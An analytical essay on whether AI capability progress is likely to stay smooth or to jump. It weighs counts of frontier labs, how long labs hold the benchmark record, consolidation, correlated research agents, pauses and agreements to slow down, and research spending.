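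The first ARC-AGI-3 gain, from 0.5% to 30.2%, was slightly smaller in percentage points than the second, from 30.2% to 62.7%, but on the S-shaped curve it required more than three times as much improvement in ability. The first gain took about four months and the second six weeks, so the underlying pace was fairly steady if the curve describes this benchmark well.

The index has the opposite weakness, because averaging can hide a real jump, as it did in the combined score for jet engines. If one of 50 equally weighted benchmarks suddenly gained a year's worth of progress, the average would move by about a week's worth. That hardly matters to someone who wants to know how useful AI is in general. But people need to know about the jump if the benchmark measures an ability that makes AI much more dangerous or lets it take over a large part of AI research.

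## Whether fewer frontier AI labs weaken the argument

If competition keeps AI progress smooth, a fall in the number of frontier labs would be a reason to expect bigger jumps. Whether the number is falling depends on how close to the best model a developer has to be to count as a frontier lab.

### Counting the labs

The strictest definition counts only companies whose models have held the top score on the Capabilities Index. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the only three in Epoch AI's table of September 2026. OpenAI held the record alone in 2023. Two companies held it at some point in 2024, two in 2025, and two in 2026 up to 1 September. By this definition, the number of companies was never high enough to fall far.

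A looser definition includes any developer whose best model at least equals the record of six months earlier, and a still looser one allows a year. Applied to the same table, the three definitions give:

| Date | Held the record that year | Within six months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1 | 1 | Unknown |
| End of 2024 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| End of 2025 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 September 2026 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

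The six-month count is too unstable to show whether the frontier is emptying. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek, Microsoft and xAI had all dropped out within a year. On 30 June 2026 the count was two, because Google's best model was half a point short of the record from the previous December. Two months later Google, Moonshot and Alibaba had caught up. xAI missed by 0.07 points, though the uncertainty range around its score was nearly four points wide. On 5 September the score to match became that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which no model from Google, Moonshot or Alibaba in the table had reached.

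The one-year count is steadier, but only because Chinese developers replaced others. Without the Chinese developers, it falls from seven to four and then rises to six. Epoch AI found that every record-setting model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Most Chinese developers therefore count as frontier labs under a one-year limit, but often not under a six-month limit.

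The number of frontier labs has risen, however, if they are counted by training computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 passed that threshold in 2023 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and that models from Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba have passed it since. A count based on a fixed threshold is almost certain to rise, because chips get cheaper and a company that has trained one such model stays in the count.

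It would be more informative to count the labs above a compute threshold that rises with the largest training run, and that count may well be falling. However, Epoch AI has no training compute estimate for most of the leading models of 2026, and it labels its estimates for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 speculative.

All counts based on the index also leave out developers doing something different. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low even if very capable in its own domain. A lab that gave up chatbots for an unusual approach would drop out of the count just as it started adding variety to the field.

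### Exits, entrants and the cost of entry

Some labs have disappeared through mergers or similar deals. Google combined its Brain laboratory with DeepMind in April 2023, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had been training its own large models.

According to Shivam's *AI in 2026*, Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its future models on Google's Gemini, after delays in its own AI plans. Apple had no model near the top, so the field lost only a possible competitor. Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, which should close in the first half of 2027, doesn't change the number of frontier labs either, because Hugging Face mainly runs a platform where developers share models. The purchase could still affect how quickly improvements spread.

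Other labs have fallen behind, which can be temporary. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was more than 11 points below the record in April 2025. Sixteen months later, after Meta had started again with a new family of models, the gap was about seven points. Mistral, a French company, was less than a year behind the record at the end of 2024, but its April 2026 model scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o1 had in December 2024.

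New labs have had little trouble raising money. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 research start-ups founded over two years, which raised $23 billion in total. The average is about $800 million, but the money is very unevenly divided. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised $8 billion. Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean has raised $1.2 billion for a company with 43 employees, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, which relays Financial Times reports.

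Thinking Machines, one of these start-ups, gives a rough idea of what such sums can achieve. Founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, it raised $2 billion. In July 2026 one of its models scored 150.2 on the index, about the same as GPT-5 had scored 11 months earlier.

Training itself can cost much less. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. At that price, the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would cost about $8 million, and the 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 about $700 million. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher, though it came out six and a half months later. These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which probably cost far more than Kimi's final run.

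*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* points out that high fixed costs can leave only a few leading projects even if progress is continuous. In AI, these costs seem to deter competition for the lead much more than competition for positions a few months behind it. A company that wants to lead has to pay for experiments with unknown results, while a follower can skip the ones that failed.

### How long a lead lasts

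Epoch AI counted 17 models that held the top position between February 2024 and June 2026. The median time at the top was about seven weeks. The Decoder took this as a sign of much fiercer competition, with faster but smaller advances than in the GPT-4 era.

The seven-week figure overstates the competition between companies, because OpenAI often broke its own record. Of the 17 record-setting models after GPT-4 in the September table, nine took the record from another company and eight were OpenAI models replacing OpenAI models. Companies held the record for a median of about 11 weeks at a time, and three of OpenAI's leads lasted between six and just over seven months. OpenAI held the record for about 80% of the time between GPT-4's release and 1 September 2026.

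Some of the nine changes may not be real. For example, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by a third of a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between labs by the time the record reached 174, so the lead has kept changing since September.

The lag between closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, shows how quickly improvements reach everyone else. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. The average gap in scores was eight points, which would equal a lag of about seven months at 14 points a year, so the estimate depends partly on the measure. Epoch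 also sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the true gap larger.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, fits the four-month estimate because it scored higher than every model released before March. The developers a few months behind the leaders are thus numerous and fairly cheap to run, so even if one or two leading labs left, others could soon reach the same level. But they could do so by copying, so catching up doesn't show that they would have found the next improvement themselves.

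### Fewer bets with more money behind each

With fewer labs, the field might try fewer independent ideas, but the remaining labs would have more money and larger teams. The backlog model accounts for overlap between searchers, so it can be used to compare these two effects.

Suppose five equal labs become three. Either the budgets of the two lost labs disappear, or the survivors share them. If a lab's rate of finding improvements rises with the square root of its budget, the backlog changes as follows:

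| Correlation between labs | Lost budgets disappear | Survivors share the lost budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% larger | 29% larger |
| 0.2 | 30% larger | No change |
| 0.5 | 11% larger | 14% smaller |

If the labs are quite similar and the money stays in the field, consolidation can shrink the backlog, because the field loses little variety and each surviving lab searches faster. These percentages don't depend on how quickly a lab finds improvements to begin with, so they are less arbitrary than the backlog in years, though the square-root rule is still a guess.

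The model assumes that a richer lab does more searching, but the lab might instead put the money into a single enormous training run. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Grok 4 took as much computation as training 86 models the size of Kimi K2.5, yet one run can test only one combination of methods. Scherer's result about research projects applies here, since a developer will try fewer ideas as each attempt becomes more expensive.

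On the other hand, some improvements need a large team, as AlphaFold 2 seems to have. If the next big improvement in AI also needs one, three large labs might find it before five smaller ones.

### Labs that work alike

The effect of losing a lab therefore depends heavily on how correlated the labs are, which nobody seems to have measured well. The correlation is probably fairly high. Rivals matched OpenAI's reasoning models within months, which would have been difficult if their own systems had been very different. The labs also train on much of the same text and hire one another's researchers. If they are this similar, losing one would have little effect on the field.

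But similar labs probably share blind spots, in which case keeping all of them open doesn't help much either. A very different small lab might do more to prevent a jump than another large lab like the rest.

Many of the start-ups are trying to be different. Singh describes them as pursuing long-term technical breakthroughs, which some put ahead of commercial returns. Fewer than 35% have released a commercial product. Conjecture has investigated systems with limited capabilities that reason in ways people can follow. Such work adds little to a count of frontier labs, but it lowers the chance that all developers will miss the same thing.

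Safe Superintelligence could also produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The company says on its website that it has one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. If it keeps to that plan, it won't sell any of the intermediate systems that Christiano expected developers to build for profit. Its rivals are selling them, so the field's best result should still rise steadily unless Safe Superintelligence finds a method the others lack.

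### Secrets and internal models

A lab with fewer rivals risks less by withholding its best model. When the record passes to another company about every 11 weeks, a lab that delayed a release by three months would often lose its lead. During one of its longer leads, OpenAI could have waited that long and still been ahead.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that AI developers explicitly hold back stronger internal models while releasing new ones every two to six weeks. Its account relies partly on rumors and leaks. If it is right, the measured lags are too short, because they compare followers' models with the models leaders have released. If a leader had its model for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months would be an actual lag of seven.

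Knowledge leaks out of labs in other ways. Sutskever, Murati and Dean all left leading companies to start their own, taking experience that patents and secrecy policies can't fully protect. According to Singh, slightly more than half of the new labs have published code. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an article in Arabic, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's internal training curves in November. Rivals can use training curves to notice a large advance but can't copy it from them, because the curves show how fast a model improves, not how to build it.

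Secrecy matters more if a lab can use its hidden model to do research. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated development at Anthropic, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. If an internal model doubles one lab's pace while the others continue as before, that lab gains a month on its rivals every month, so a two-month lead becomes an eight-month lead after half a year. Rivals can't copy the internal model unless someone leaks or steals it.

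In that case the number of frontier labs would fall to one without anybody leaving the field. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* argues that if there is a jump around human-level AI, one project will presumably reach it first and be alone at the frontier. So if a future observer found that jumps and small numbers of labs went together, they couldn't conclude that the small numbers had caused the jumps. The paper adds that an advance would spread more easily to other projects if AIs could exchange pieces of code or knowledge, which would bring the number of frontier labs back up.

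### Thousands of agents in one lab

AI agents might make up for a loss of labs, since one company can run thousands of them on different research problems. But making the agents varied is much harder than adding more of them. Agents running on the same model share the same training data and differ mainly in their instructions and in what they have seen since they started.

By the formula for the effective number of searchers, a thousand agents with a correlation of 0.01 are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. At 0.1 they are equivalent to ten, and at 0.5 to only two. The effective number can't exceed one divided by the correlation, so running a million agents instead wouldn't add much at 0.1 or 0.5. Nobody knows which correlation is realistic for AI research, and a lab could lower it by giving agents different data or goals.

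Agents can still search very fast, even if they search in the same places. They should quickly use up the improvements they can recognize, leaving a smaller backlog of those their model tends to miss.

A new model could then find much of the remainder at once, because the lab can switch all of its agents to it on the same day. If the old model's agents overlooked a tenth of the improvements that became possible over six months, the new agents would have about three weeks' worth of progress left to find. If the old agents overlooked half, the new ones would have three months' worth. Frequent new models keep this kind of jump small.

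AI agents may also make the number of labs more important than it is now. A lab with a few hundred human researchers has some variety of ideas even without competitors, because those researchers have different educations and opinions. If agents based on one model do most of the work, much of that variety could disappear, and a second lab with its own model would be the main source of different ideas. Training on the same text may have made the two models similar, but probably less similar than two copies of one model.

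### Pauses and agreements to slow down

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks. In September it paused further work with its most capable models, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for public release in October. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that labs must improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed it.

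Releases continued nonetheless. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that on 7 October Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI began rolling out a new GPT-6 interface.

The pauses could build a backlog, but the jump after a short pause would be barely noticeable. At 14 points a year on the Capabilities Index, two weeks of progress amounts to about half a point. Three months amounts to 3.5 points, about as much as the largest single step in the record between o1 and June 2026.

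The effect also depends on whether a lab stops its research or only its releases. If it keeps doing research but delays its releases, everything it has learned in the meantime can appear at once. Shelving one model has the same effect on a smaller scale, because the public sees two steps as one when the successor comes out.

If research stops during a pause, the improvements still have to be found afterwards. In the backlog model with twenty searchers and half a year of undiscovered progress, a three-month pause adds another three months' worth. The field needs about four months to recover half of that, so progress is faster than usual for a while but doesn't jump. Pausing training while companies continue to build data centers is riskier. Globaia puts the growth of AI computing power at fivefold a year, and at that rate about 50% more would be available for the first training run after a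 three-month pause.

If only one lab pauses, its rivals keep improving on the field's best results, as TSMC and Samsung did when Intel was late. A joint pause removes this protection, because independent labs that stop and restart together affect the timing of progress as a single lab would, even though the number of labs hasn't changed.

Some cooperation of this kind has begun. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports OpenAI saying that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. Amodei asked the US government to mediate such cooperation or at least enable it. Critics called the labs' informal agreement a cartel. Whether or not they are right, companies that coordinate their pace compete less on speed.

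An agreement could also make progress smoother, as the chip industry's roadmap did, if it limited the size of advances and not just their number. Pachocki's proposal for AI goes partway toward this. According to Elbadil, he urged companies to adopt a common statistical measure of how well models predict text and to use it to set their pace before they reach critical levels of capability. Labs that kept to such limits would have to slow down before a large advance rather than after it, but developers outside the agreement could still make one.

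### Whether spending is growing too fast

Christiano thought his argument would weaken if the world suddenly spent ten times as much on research in one year as in all previous years combined. That doesn't seem to have happened so far. In 2021, he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. If that figure had tripled every year, it would have reached $2.4 trillion in 2026, not far below what the whole world spends on research of every kind. AI research can't be that large a share of the total, so unless his guess was much too high, spending has grown less than threefold a year on average. To meet his condition, it would have to grow about elevenfold in a year.

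Past growth also makes the condition harder to meet. If spending doubled every year from 2021, it totaled $310 billion by the end of 2025, and spending ten times that total in a single year would take more than $3 trillion. No group of companies could suddenly raise that much for research. The field would have to be much smaller for anyone to spend so many times its past total in one year.

Growth well below elevenfold might still be too fast for the argument to hold. Spending that grows two- to threefold a year pays for a lot of new work at once, though in Kortum's model such steady growth causes no jump.

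The money going to new labs gives some idea of the change since 2021. Singh reports $23 billion for 29 start-ups, or about $11.5 billion a year, which is slightly more than Christiano's guess for the entire world five years earlier. Not all of that money has been spent on research yet.

Capital expenditure on data centers and chips is easier to track than research spending, but it isn't a substitute for it. If a company spends $100 billion on data centers that last five years and uses 30% of their capacity for research, that comes to about $6 billion of research a year. The other 70% is used to answer customers' questions, which improves the next model only through the revenue it brings in.

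That unused potential could matter in a crisis or a race. If the company raised the share of its data center capacity used for research from 30% to 90%, its research computing would triple within days without new investment. Tripling would still fall well short of Christiano's condition, and it would add no researchers unless AI agents could do the work. But it is the most plausible way for research effort to rise much faster than budgets.

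Better figures should become available. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, and companies listed in the United States must publish regular accounts, which normally show research and development spending as a separate item.

### When losing a lab would matter

Losing a lab would leave a large backlog of neglected improvements only if nobody else was pursuing the same line of research and the lab's own researchers abandoned it. Many researchers who left OpenAI and Google have instead founded companies to pursue their ideas. Even a large backlog would cause a jump only if somebody then found those improvements much faster than the remaining labs could.

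The number of days a lab has held the record is a poor guide to how much variety the field would lose if that lab left. Google held the record for only 39 of the 1,267 days between GPT-4's release and 1 September 2026, so removing it would barely change the record's history. But its laboratory produced AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and the company designs its own AI chips, which Shivam says it now supplies to nearly 100 customers. Google's exit from AI research would probably reduce the field's variety more than the exit of a company that had led more often but used methods closer to everyone else's.

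A merger between the two most frequent leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, would matter for a different reason. If they had been one company from the start and nothing else had changed, that company would have held the record continuously for the first two years after GPT-4 and for all but 39 days since. It could have held back a finished model for many months with little risk that a rival would release a better one. Its research might have been just as varied and its budget just as large, but a year of progress could have reached the public in one release.
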